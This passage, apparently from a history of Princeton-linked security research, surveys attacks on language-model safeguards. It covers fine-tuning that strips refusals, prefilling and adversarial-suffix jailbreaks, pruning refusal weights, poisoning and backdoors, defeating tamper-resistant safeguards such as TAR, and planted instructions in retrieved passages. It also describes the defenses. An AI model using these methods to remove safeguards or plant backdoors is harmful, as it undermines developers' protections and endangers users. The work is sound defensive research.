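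The company could also add its own refusal examples to every customer's data. When the researchers mixed 100 of these with the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding ten refusals to the identity examples cut the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%, but adding even 1,000 to Alpaca cut it only from 31.8% to 22.1%. In every case the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning.

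A third option is to test the finished model before releasing it. The paper also applied the backdoor idea to language models, showing that a fine-tuned model can pass such a test and still misbehave when a hidden trigger appears.

The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing them. They also addressed lawmakers, because some U.S. proposals relied on testing models before release, and fine-tuning can change a model afterwards. They noted that it was unclear who, if anyone, would be liable if one company built in safeguards and another removed them, perhaps by accident.

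### Old colleagues and new ones

Mittal and Peter Henderson advised the project equally. The threat model and the backdoor test followed from earlier work by Mittal, Qi and Xie. Two coauthors at Virginia Tech, Yi Zeng and Ruoxi Jia, had also worked on data poisoning and had helped write *ASSET*, the paper that criticized the Princeton group's confusion training.

Henderson had already written about liability for harmful AI speech and about "self-destructing" models that are hard to retrain for harmful purposes. The paper cites both works. Its legal discussion and its call for safeguards that survive fine-tuning probably owe much to him. The benchmark built from the companies' own terms of use also fits his interests, though the paper doesn't record who proposed it.

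Other groups were working on the same problem, and discovering it did not require Princeton's experience with backdoors. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, credit two other teams with similar findings in late 2023. One of those teams removed GPT-4's protections by fine-tuning.

### Refusals in the first few words

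To explain why five updates would undo so much safety training, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the training mostly changes how a reply begins. Llama 2's chat model began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the opening affects the rest of the reply.

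To measure the depth of the change, the researchers compared each aligned model with its base model, the version before training to follow instructions and refuse. They gave both models the same harmful request and the opening of the same harmful answer, and looked at the probabilities for the next token. If the aligned model gives token v the probability p(v) and the base model gives it q(v), the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

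D = sum over v of p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

Suppose a reply can start in only two ways, refusal or compliance. The aligned model gives refusal a probability of 0.99 and compliance 0.01, while the base model gives them 0.30 and 0.70. The divergence between them is then 1.14. If, at some later position, the aligned model gives the two options 0.55 and 0.45 and the base model gives each 0.50, the divergence is only 0.005. For both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

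In a second experiment, the researchers wrote the start of a refusal for the base models and let them continue. When the response began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmfulness rate of the Llama 2 base model fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and Gemma's from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had learned from ordinary text that an explanation usually follows such words, so safety training can achieve a low harmfulness rate just by making the refusal's first words more likely.

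Nothing in the usual training discourages this shortcut. People who write example replies don't start to answer a harmful request and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good replies that it generates itself. A model that always opens with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so this training has little chance to correct what would follow.

This one explanation covers several known weaknesses:

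- Prefilling. If an attacker supplies the first few tokens of a compliant answer, the model has passed the point where it would normally refuse. With five such tokens, the Llama 2 chat model gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time, and with 40 it did so 57.0% of the time.
- Adversarial text. Attacks like that of Zou and colleagues search for text that makes the reply begin with an agreement, and a compliant answer then tends to follow.
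- Repeated sampling. An attacker who varies the randomness of the output and asks often enough will sometimes get a reply that doesn't open with a refusal.
- Fine-tuning. Harmful examples produce the largest losses and gradients at the first few tokens, where the aligned model differs most from them. In one test, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates.

The evidence for the last of these is less direct. Large early gradients show where fine-tuning changes the model most, but not that those changes alone remove the refusals. The researchers therefore tested the explanation with the second of two remedies, which limited the changes.

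### Two remedies

The first remedy trains the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. Each example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The researchers cut h off after k tokens and trained the model to continue with r:

minimize over θ: 0.2 · [ average of −log p(r | x, first k tokens of h) ] + 0.8 · [ average of −log p(y′ | x′) ]

Half the time k was 0, as in ordinary safety training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests x′ and the original model's answers y′ to keep the model useful. Training with only 256 harmful examples changed the Llama 2 chat model's success rates as follows.

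| Attack | Original model | After the first remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial text, the group's 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial text, an older benchmark | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, the group's 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model remained almost as useful, winning 49.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8%. But the adversarial text in this test was optimized for the opening of the reply. An attacker who knew about the remedy could target more of the reply, so the table may overstate the protection. Harmful fine-tuning still worked, although often less well than on the original model.

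The second remedy is for companies that control the fine-tuning. It weakens the training signal at any token whose probability has already risen far above its original value. Let R be the token's probability in the fine-tuned model divided by its probability in the original. The new objective multiplies the usual gradient at position t by

wₜ = 2 / ( 1 + R^βₜ )

R starts at 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Once a token's probability has risen tenfold, the weight is 0.02 if βₜ is 2, but 0.89 if βₜ is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the model can learn new content but can hardly change how its replies begin.

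The table gives attack success rates for the Llama 2 chat model. The last two rows cover harmless tasks, summarizing conversations and solving school mathematics problems.

| Fine-tuning data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Identity examples | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% |
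| Conversation summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Mathematics problems | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The constraint hardly affected the quality of the summaries. Llama 2's accuracy on mathematics was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it, while Gemma's accuracy did not drop. Protecting five of the first few tokens blocked most of the damage, which is good evidence that those tokens matter. It is weaker evidence that the constraint is secure, since all three attacks came from the 2023 paper and were not designed to get around it. The constraint also doesn't help with open weights, because an attacker who runs the training can leave it out.

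The methods came largely from alignment research. The constrained objective drew on techniques for training models on human preferences, and three coauthors worked at Google DeepMind. Henderson, now at Princeton, and Mittal were again among the senior authors.

Later work has both supported and complicated the diagnosis. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) repeated the measurement by token position on models trained in stages. Between positions 20 and 100, staged training suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, and the models resisted prefilling better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state still differs between harmful and harmless answers far into a reply. The difference is clearest when the researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. Safety training may therefore affect the internal state further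 into a reply than the output probabilities suggest, even if the model doesn't use that information to stop.

### The weights behind a refusal

Wei and colleagues looked for the source of refusals in the weights. They collected harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with answers, and scored each weight w on both sets by

importance = average of | w · ∂L/∂w |

Multiplying a weight by the slope of the loss at that weight estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.02 scores 0.01. Deleting the weights that scored highest on refusals cut the Llama 2 chat model's average accuracy on six language tests from 58% to about 35%. When the team spared the weights that also scored highly on ordinary requests, deleting less than 3% of all weights raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%, while accuracy stayed above 50%.

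They found the same pattern when they split each weight matrix into simple components, called ranks. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks undid most refusals. In one case, the model answered 71% of harmful requests without any further attack, and its accuracy stayed at 58%.

Two of their measures make these results look better than they are. Three of the six tests offer two choices and the others usually four, so guessing would score about 37.5% on average, and a fall from 58% to 50% is a larger loss than it appears. The team also counted any reply without the usual refusal phrases as a successful attack, even if it wouldn't have helped anyone do harm.

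Freezing the few weights that refusals seem to depend on mostly failed to protect refusals during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, the attack success rate was 94% with nothing frozen and 89% with about two-thirds of the safety-critical weights frozen. Freezing helped noticeably only with ten examples. The researchers suspected that fine-tuning creates new ways to bypass the old mechanism. The constraint on the first tokens may work better because it limits the model's output, whichever weights fine-tuning changes.

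Members of Mittal's group had worked on a related problem in 2020. Pruning removes weights from a network so that it runs on smaller devices, usually starting with the smallest weights. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, let the goal of robustness decide which weights to remove:

minimize over m: average adversarial loss of the network with weights θ ⊙ m, where m keeps at most k weights

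Each entry of m is 0 or 1, so gradient descent can't adjust it directly. The researchers instead gave every weight an adjustable importance score, ran the network with only the k highest-scoring weights, and used the gradients to update all the scores. They set the starting scores in proportion to the weights because random ones worked badly.

*HYDRA* removed 99% of the weights from a CIFAR-10 network that had 82.7% ordinary and 51.9% robust accuracy. The pruned network reached 73.2% and 41.7%, compared with 63.2% and 34.1% when the smallest weights were removed instead. The researchers also took an ordinary network with no robustness and found that half of its weights, without retraining, formed a network with 43.5% robust accuracy.

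Both projects concern which weights a desirable behavior depends on, and Mittal co-wrote both papers. But there is little sign that one led to the other. Wei and colleagues thank Sehwag for feedback but don't cite *HYDRA*, and they took their scoring methods from other pruning research. Their contribution statement credits the core ideas to Boyi Wei, Kaixuan Huang and Yangsibo Huang, and the survey of pruning to Mengzhou Xia. None of these four had worked on the group's image defenses. Henderson and Mengdi Wang were the senior advisers.

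### Poisoning a model to reveal private data

Song's membership attacks had not altered the training data. In *Teach LLMs to Phish*, Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who poisons the data and later queries the model. The victim might be a company that fine-tunes a language model on its customers' records, a situation that Panda, Zhang and colleagues had described in an earlier workshop paper, *Teach GPT To Phish*.

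The attacker adds a few dozen harmless-looking sentences to the training data, knowing only roughly how the private records are written. The added sentences make the model more likely to memorize and reveal details such as credit card numbers. Panda and his coauthors reported success rates above 10% and sometimes as high as 50%. Unlike membership inference, this attack can recover part of the record itself.

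Mittal was a coauthor, and Panda had worked on poisoning in federated learning, so the project continued two of the group's older subjects. *Truth Serum* (2022) had already combined them, showing that poisoning can make models leak their training data. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) applied the phishing idea to people who download a stranger's model and merge its weights with their own model's.

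### How much poison a large model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Researchers had usually measured poison as a share. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed share would require an attacker to plant more documents. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, included Nicholas Carlini.

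The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch and planted a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every size, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

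The largest commercial models have many more than 13 billion weights, and gibberish is easy to measure but does little harm. Souly and colleagues also used fine-tuning to plant a more dangerous backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests. As with the gibberish backdoor, success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data.

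Souly's team also repeated some of the fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Qi and his coauthors had warned OpenAI about this route in 2023, but the company's checks evidently still let such data through.

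## 2024–2026: Testing language-model safeguards against adaptive attackers

A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect its customers' data and control the training. It can do neither once it has published a model's weights, so any safeguard has to be in the weights and survive whatever people do to them. In 2024, two teams claimed to have built safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested both (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) and found that modest changes to the original evaluations could make the safeguards fail. Their coauthors included Mittal, Henderson and Xie at Princeton, and four people affiliated with Google, one of whom was Carlini.

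### Two safeguards built into the weights

Domenic Rosati and colleagues developed the first safeguard, RepNoise. It tries to remove harmful information by making the model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise:

minimize over θ: [loss on ordinary text] − α · [loss on harmful examples] + β · [divergence between their representations and random noise]

The first term keeps the model useful, the second makes harmful answers less likely, and the third is meant to remove any harmful information that fine-tuning could recover. Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to the Llama 2 chat model and reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that training with large steps could defeat the defense.

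The other safeguard, TAR, comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Its main purpose is to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons. A first stage pushes the representations of dangerous text toward random vectors. The second stage resembles adversarial training, except that the simulated attacker changes the weights instead of a picture:

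minimize over θ: α · [ average over simulated attacks of R(θ′) ] + β · [loss on ordinary text]

Here θ′ is the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack, and R is low if the attacked model's predictions on dangerous text are still uncertain. The exact gradient is hard to compute because an attack consists of many training steps. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, computes the gradient at θ′ and applies it to θ.

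Tamirisa and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing gives 25%. According to Qi and colleagues, Tamirisa's team tested TAR against 28 attacks and claimed that it could withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

### The same attacks, run again

The order of the training examples partly affects the result of fine-tuning. Rosati's code always used the same order. Qi and colleagues kept the model, code, settings, data and scoring the same, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. Rosati's published results fell within the range of these runs. But at two of the three step sizes tested, the most successful attack left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

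TAR had the same problem. Tamirisa's team had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on biosecurity questions only to about 45%. In the re-test, the best of five runs of each attack reached more than 60%, compared with about 71% for the unprotected model. An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so the average result is a poor measure of security. If an attack works one time in five, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success.

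The group also replaced both teams' training code with a widely used program from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The attacks became more reliable, and the model with RepNoise became as harmful as the one without it. Rosati's code had computed the loss on the questions and padding as well as on the answers. About three-quarters of the test examples had also appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. When the group repeated the test with separate sets of questions, RepNoise still made no significant difference.

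The researchers plotted the loss during fine-tuning to see why TAR stopped some attacks. The loss jumped in the first few steps because the protected model produced very large gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. When the researchers added a standard technique for stabilizing the start of training, the attack succeeded consistently with about the same amount of compute. This was the paper's clearest adaptive attack, because they designed it after studying how TAR worked. TAR's weakness resembles the obfuscated gradients that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found in image defenses in 2018.

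Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported that fine-tuning only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning, largely defeats TAR. However, their main table averaged the results of all 28 attacks, and only two were of this kind. If 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 65%, the average is 28%, which makes the defense look successful.

### Hidden knowledge and side effects

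Both teams described their methods as removing or unlearning harmful information. If a model had lost that information, harmless training data should not bring it back. Yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored harmful answers in the RepNoise model. Rosati and colleagues had claimed protection only against attacks using data similar to RepNoise's own, so this result weakens their explanation more than their security claim. With TAR, training on text that the method was supposed to leave intact largely restored accuracy on biosecurity questions. In some runs it also restored accuracy on questions about chemical security and cybersecurity.

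Even without fine-tuning, the first version of TAR had removed less knowledge than the usual test suggested. That test checks which of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability of coming next, and by that measure accuracy was 24.0%. When Qi and colleagues instead put each question in the model's normal chat format and had GPT-4o or a person find the answer in the reply, accuracy rose above 45%.

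Tamirisa's team independently released a second version, explaining that the text meant to preserve ordinary knowledge had mistakenly included biology. This version did not improve when the format changed, but both versions had serious side effects. The marker in the second row of the table normally opens a text.

| Test | Unprotected Llama 3 | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
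| Biosecurity questions, usual format | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| The same questions with an opening marker | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| General knowledge | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The last row uses the 330 harmful instructions from the group's 2023 fine-tuning study. The protected models often wrote nonsense on ordinary tasks, and the second version also gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its steady score on the biosecurity questions may therefore be partly due to a general inability to discuss biology.

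### Narrower claims

Qi and colleagues recommended that developers of safeguards repeat each attack with different random orders and report the worst result. They also advised using well-tested attack code and checking for side effects on many tasks. They said developers should try other question formats and fine-tune the model on unrelated data before claiming that it has unlearned something.

Their broadest recommendation was to test a safeguard against the whole threat model or narrow the claims made for it. They compared a narrower claim to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A safeguard that kept companies from accidentally weakening a model's refusals would be useful even if a determined attacker could remove it.

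The procedure closely follows the group's 2022 study of backdoor defenses:

1. Name the assumption. In 2022, it was that poisoned and clean samples form separate clusters. In the new study, it was that fine-tuning could not recover what the safeguards had suppressed.
2. Build a counterexample. The backdoor study used poisoned pictures with deliberately mixed labels. The new study used a stabilized attack and harmless training data.
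3. Retest. Both studies ran the defenses against the new attacks and compared the results with those for ordinary attacks.
4. Narrow the claim. The main qualification to the 2022 result came in the group's next paper, which showed that a larger network made the hidden poison easier to find. In the new study, narrower claims were the central recommendation.

The main difference is in the second step. Evading the clustering defenses had required a new kind of poisoning, while running an existing attack a few more times was often enough to defeat RepNoise and TAR. The durability paper bases its warning on the history of image defenses, citing the re-tests by Carlini and Wagner, Athalye and colleagues, and Tramèr and colleagues. Carlini took part in all three, so the paper can't show how much of the method came from Princeton's own experience.

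### The safeguard authors' response and later attempts

The teams cooperated. Qi and colleagues checked their versions of both methods with the original authors, and they thank Rosati and Tamirisa for comments. At the TAR team's request, they reported results for the second version by default. Tamirisa and colleagues thank Qi, Wei, Carlini, Mittal and Henderson for discussions. In the abstract of their published version, they claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning, well below the earlier 5,000. The smaller number fits the advice to narrow claims, though they may have had other reasons.

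*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data. This leaves less dangerous knowledge for fine-tuning on harmless text to recover, though an attacker who can find the missing material may still be able to teach it to the model. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, calls this the biggest advance so far but considers the barriers to removing safeguards still very low. It also warns that a capable model could help an attacker with the engineering needed to get around them.

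*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires, and without changing the weights. Its tests include a model whose developers built safety into the original training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that defenses meant to stop harmful fine-tuning are vulnerable to simple attacks. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), developers' public disclosures do not suggest that they rigorously test what open models can do after someone has removed the safeguards.

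### Longer reasoning as a defense

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and writes more of them if its operator allows more computation. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that this extra computation made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more resistant to various attacks. In many cases the attack success rate approached zero, with important exceptions. The models had received no adversarial training for these tasks.

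*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) examined the claim on 12 open models. The coauthors included Mittal, as well as Sitawarin and Sehwag, who by then worked at Google DeepMind and took part only as advisers. The team set a reasoning budget of between 100 and 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, the program made it answer at once, and if it began to finish early, the program added "Wait" to keep it going.

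Longer reasoning helped when Wu and colleagues judged only the final answers. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with the smallest reasoning budget and 75% with the largest. Its success rate at protecting a secret in its own instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. The prompts had told the models not to follow other instructions, and the team suggested that longer reasoning helped the models recognize and obey that rule. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, perhaps because it is often unclear whether a request is harmful.

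These results assume that the attacker can't read the reasoning, but open models and some commercial services show it. Suppose that each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it. For a reasoning text of L tokens,

probability of at least one harmful token ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If p is one in 10,000, the bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

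The team then evaluated the reasoning itself. For a 14-billion-parameter model in the DeepSeek R1 series, the reasoning stayed free of planted instructions in about 90% of cases with the smallest reasoning budget, but in fewer than 20% with the largest. Its protection of secrets fell by roughly 60 percentage points. On harmful requests, the reasoning models' robustness fell by 20 to 40 points. Wu and colleagues call this an inverse scaling law. A decline is expected because adding text to the reasoning can't remove anything already revealed, so the experiments are mainly useful for showing how large the effect can be.

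The practical harm depends on what the attacker wants. A password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, even if the final answer leaves it out. Dangerous instructions in the reasoning can be as useful to an attacker as those in the answer. But someone who plants an instruction in a document usually wants to change the final output, so the large drop in the planted-instruction test is the least worrying.

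Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. Some models can use outside tools while they reason, so a planted instruction could trigger a harmful action before the final answer. In a simulation, Phi-4-reasoning's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its token budget grew from 100 to 8,000. The model had no real tools, so the team could only check whether it wrote a request to use one. In a separate public competition, participants extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

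Wu and colleagues changed what the attacker could see but left designing attacks for the reasoning text to later work, so an adaptive attacker might do more damage than their tests showed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust. Even light training on attacked data could therefore make longer reasoning more effective.

### Why adaptive tests are harder on language models

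RobustBench limits how far an attacker may change each picture, but researchers have not agreed on a similar limit for language models. An attacker can write almost any text, and an attacker with the model's weights can alter them in countless ways. A defense trained on known attacks may therefore fail against new ones, as TAR did.

Researchers had already studied this problem in image classifiers. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found that existing defenses gave little protection against attacks not seen in training. At Princeton, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) studied the same problem in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. A year later, they and several colleagues, including Xiang and Sehwag, introduced MultiRobustBench, which tests classifiers against several kinds of attack.

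Sitawarin was a main contributor to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent language-model defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues argue that such defenses are now tested less rigorously than image defenses were a decade ago. Many researchers reuse a fixed set of old jailbreaks, or run a general attack with little computing power and without adapting it to the defense.

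Projected gradient descent takes little computation and finds adversarial images far more effectively than people can. Searching for adversarial text takes much more. The method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 runs for 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize about 20 tokens. Even then, skilled people often find better attacks by trial and error. Nasr and colleagues therefore used a competition with more than 500 participants alongside their automated attacks. They did not tightly limit computing power, arguing that a defense is not secure if ordinary hardware can break it in a day.

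Scoring attacks is also difficult, because a model's replies have no correct label to check against. Automatic judges make mistakes, and an attack that searches for a high score may find text that the judge wrongly marks as a success. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) created *JailbreakBench* to make jailbreak results easier to compare. Five of them, including Sehwag and Croce, had also worked on RobustBench. JailbreakBench has 100 kinds of harmful request, a stated threat model, and standard system instructions, chat formats and scoring methods. It also has a public leaderboard and a growing collection of adversarial prompts. Standard formats and scoring would prevent some of the discrepancies that Qi and colleagues found with TAR. The stored prompts are less useful for testing a new defense, because attackers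 wrote them without knowing how it would work.

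## 2024–2026: Certified defenses for text that models retrieve

RepNoise and TAR had no proofs of robustness, and modest changes to the attacks could defeat them. Chong Xiang, Mittal and others developed a provable defense against a different threat to language models, using an idea close to the one behind their patch defenses.

A language model's training doesn't cover later events, so many services search for relevant documents and add them to the model's input along with the question. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Google's AI Overviews use it, and they once suggested putting glue on pizza because of an unreliable web page. An attacker can publish pages that state a falsehood, such as that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain, or that contain instructions for the model to follow.

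In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), including David Wagner of Berkeley, gave Llama 2 ten passages from Google Search for each of 100 questions about the news. When they replaced one passage with repeated instructions to give a wrong answer, the model gave that answer 97% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 61% to 1%.

In their threat model, the attacker knows everything about the model and the defense and can insert a fixed number of passages, with any content and at any rank. The attacker can't alter the genuine passages, but each inserted passage pushes the lowest-ranked genuine one off the list.

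### One answer from each passage

The defense, RobustRAG, has the model answer the question from each passage separately, so one planted passage among ten can corrupt only one answer. The hard part is combining the answers safely.

For multiple-choice questions, a majority vote is enough. If one of ten passages is planted, and six of the genuine ones support A and three support B, the attacker can give B at most four votes, so A is certain to win.

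Free-form answers need a different method, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" would count as different votes. The keyword version works as follows:

1. The model answers from each passage, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
3. The program keeps every keyword whose count is at least μ = min(0.2 · n, 3), where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know".
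4. The model sees the question and the remaining keywords, but none of the passages, and writes the final answer.

Suppose that nine genuine passages and one planted passage all produce answers to a question about the highest mountain. Then n is 10 and μ is 2. Eight genuine answers contain "Everest", one of those eight also contains "Sagarmatha" (its Nepali name), and the ninth says "K2". The attacker controls only the tenth answer, so "Everest" always stays, and a new keyword such as "Fuji" never gets past a count of 1. But the attacker can bring back "Sagarmatha", "K2" or both by repeating them in that answer. This makes four keyword sets possible: "Everest" alone, "Everest" with either of the other names, or all three. The certification program runs the model on all four sets and records the worst result. If every final answer is correct, no planted passage can make the defense fail on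 this question.

The certificate depends on having enough useful passages. If only four genuine passages produce an answer, the planted one brings n to 5 and μ to 1, so "Fuji" survives. The published pseudocode for certification considers only keywords from the genuine answers and doesn't check for this case, so a sound program must add a check. Questions with so few useful passages may not be rare, since a later study found the correct answer in only 26% of the documents retrieved for these news questions.

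The other version combines the passages' predictions as the model writes. At each step, the model computes next-token probabilities from each passage separately, and the program adds them up. One passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If "Everest" has 7.2 from the nine genuine passages and "K2" has 1.1, the attacker's one passage can't close the gap of 6.1.

For long answers, the program chooses the leading token only if its lead exceeds a threshold η. Otherwise it uses the token the model would write without any passages, which the attacker can't influence. With η at 4 and one planted passage, there are three possibilities, depending on the lead among the genuine passages:

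- Above 5, the leading token always wins.
- Above 3 and up to 5, the attacker can decide between the leading token and the one written without passages.
- At 3 or below, the program always uses the token written without passages.

The certification program follows both branches whenever the attacker has a choice, and scores every reply that could result. Some tests had more than a thousand possible replies, so the researchers scored a random 100, which makes those results estimates rather than guarantees.

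### Certified and ordinary accuracy

The table shows results for ten passages, one of them planted. Natural Questions contains general-knowledge questions, and RealtimeQA contains questions about the news.

| Model and questions | Ordinary accuracy, no defense | Keywords, ordinary | Keywords, certified | Token by token, ordinary | Token by token, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, RealtimeQA | 69% | 71% | 38% | 62% | 37% |
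| Llama 2 7B, RealtimeQA | 61% | 64% | 34% | 61% | 31% |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5, RealtimeQA | 65.4% | 56.4% | 37.8% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 58.8% | 54.2% | 37.0% | not tested | not tested |

Certified accuracy was much higher on multiple-choice questions, at 69% to 71%. The certificates also use a lenient test of correctness. An answer passes if it contains the reference answer anywhere, so "Everest or K2" would count as correct if the reference answer were "Everest".

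Xiang and colleagues describe the loss of ordinary accuracy on question answering as minimal in most cases. That is fair for the two smaller models, but GPT-3.5 lost nine points on RealtimeQA. The quality of short biographies fell more, because a list of keywords leaves out most of what belongs in a biography. A language model scored the biographies from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5's average fell from 76.6 to 59.4, and its certified score was only 24.0.

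Certified accuracy also fell against a stronger attacker who can rewrite any one of the original passages, including the most useful one. For Mistral on RealtimeQA, it dropped to 28% with the keyword method and 23% with the token-by-token method. Answering from each passage separately made the system 1.2 to 3.7 times slower.

### How far the comparison with patches goes

PatchGuard, the patch defense that Xiang led in 2020, has a similar structure. The attacker fully controls the pixels under a patch, just as they control the text of a planted passage. PatchGuard uses small receptive fields to limit how many of the network's features the patch can affect, much as generating a separate answer from each passage prevents the planted one from affecting the answers based on the other nine. Robust masking then limits how much the corrupted features can change the total, as keyword counts and bounded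 probabilities do for text. Xiang and his coauthors don't make this comparison, and cite PatchGuard only as one of several earlier certified classifiers.

RobustRAG differs most from PatchGuard in the last step. PatchGuard's robust masking removes the part of the image with the highest score for each label. RobustRAG limits how much any passage can contribute, without trying to remove the planted one. This approach is closer to Clipped BagNet, a competing defense to PatchGuard.

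Separation is also easier for text because passages arrive already separate. RobustRAG can therefore use an unmodified language model, whereas PatchGuard needed a special, less accurate network. But some questions can't be answered from any single passage, such as when one passage names a city and another names its mayor. Xiang's team left such questions to later work and suggested that a system could split them into simpler ones.

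The limit on the attacker is also less reliable for retrieved text than for stickers, which have a physical size, because someone who can get one page into the search results may be able to get five in. With five of the ten passages planted, RobustRAG's certified accuracy on RealtimeQA was zero. Because a text answer doesn't come from a fixed list of labels, the certification program has to generate every possible reply and judge the worst one, whereas PatchGuard only has to compare scores.

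### Using the ranking of documents

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, tried to recover the information that keywords throw away. Xiang and Mittal were among the coauthors. Their method uses the separate answers only to choose which documents to trust, then gives those documents to the model in full:

1. The model answers from each document alone, and the program drops any document that produces "I don't know".
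2. Another model, trained to recognize contradictions, compares every pair of answers.
3. The program finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
4. The model answers the question from that set.

If documents 1 and 2 support Everest and documents 3 and 4 support Fuji, the sets are tied in size, so the rule chooses Everest, the answer with the higher-ranked documents. If the attacker's documents supporting Fuji held the top two places, the same rule would choose Fuji. RobustRAG's designers had refused to rely on rankings because attackers can manipulate them. Shen and her coauthors argue that the top places are the hardest to capture because search engines have spent more than two decades defending their rankings.

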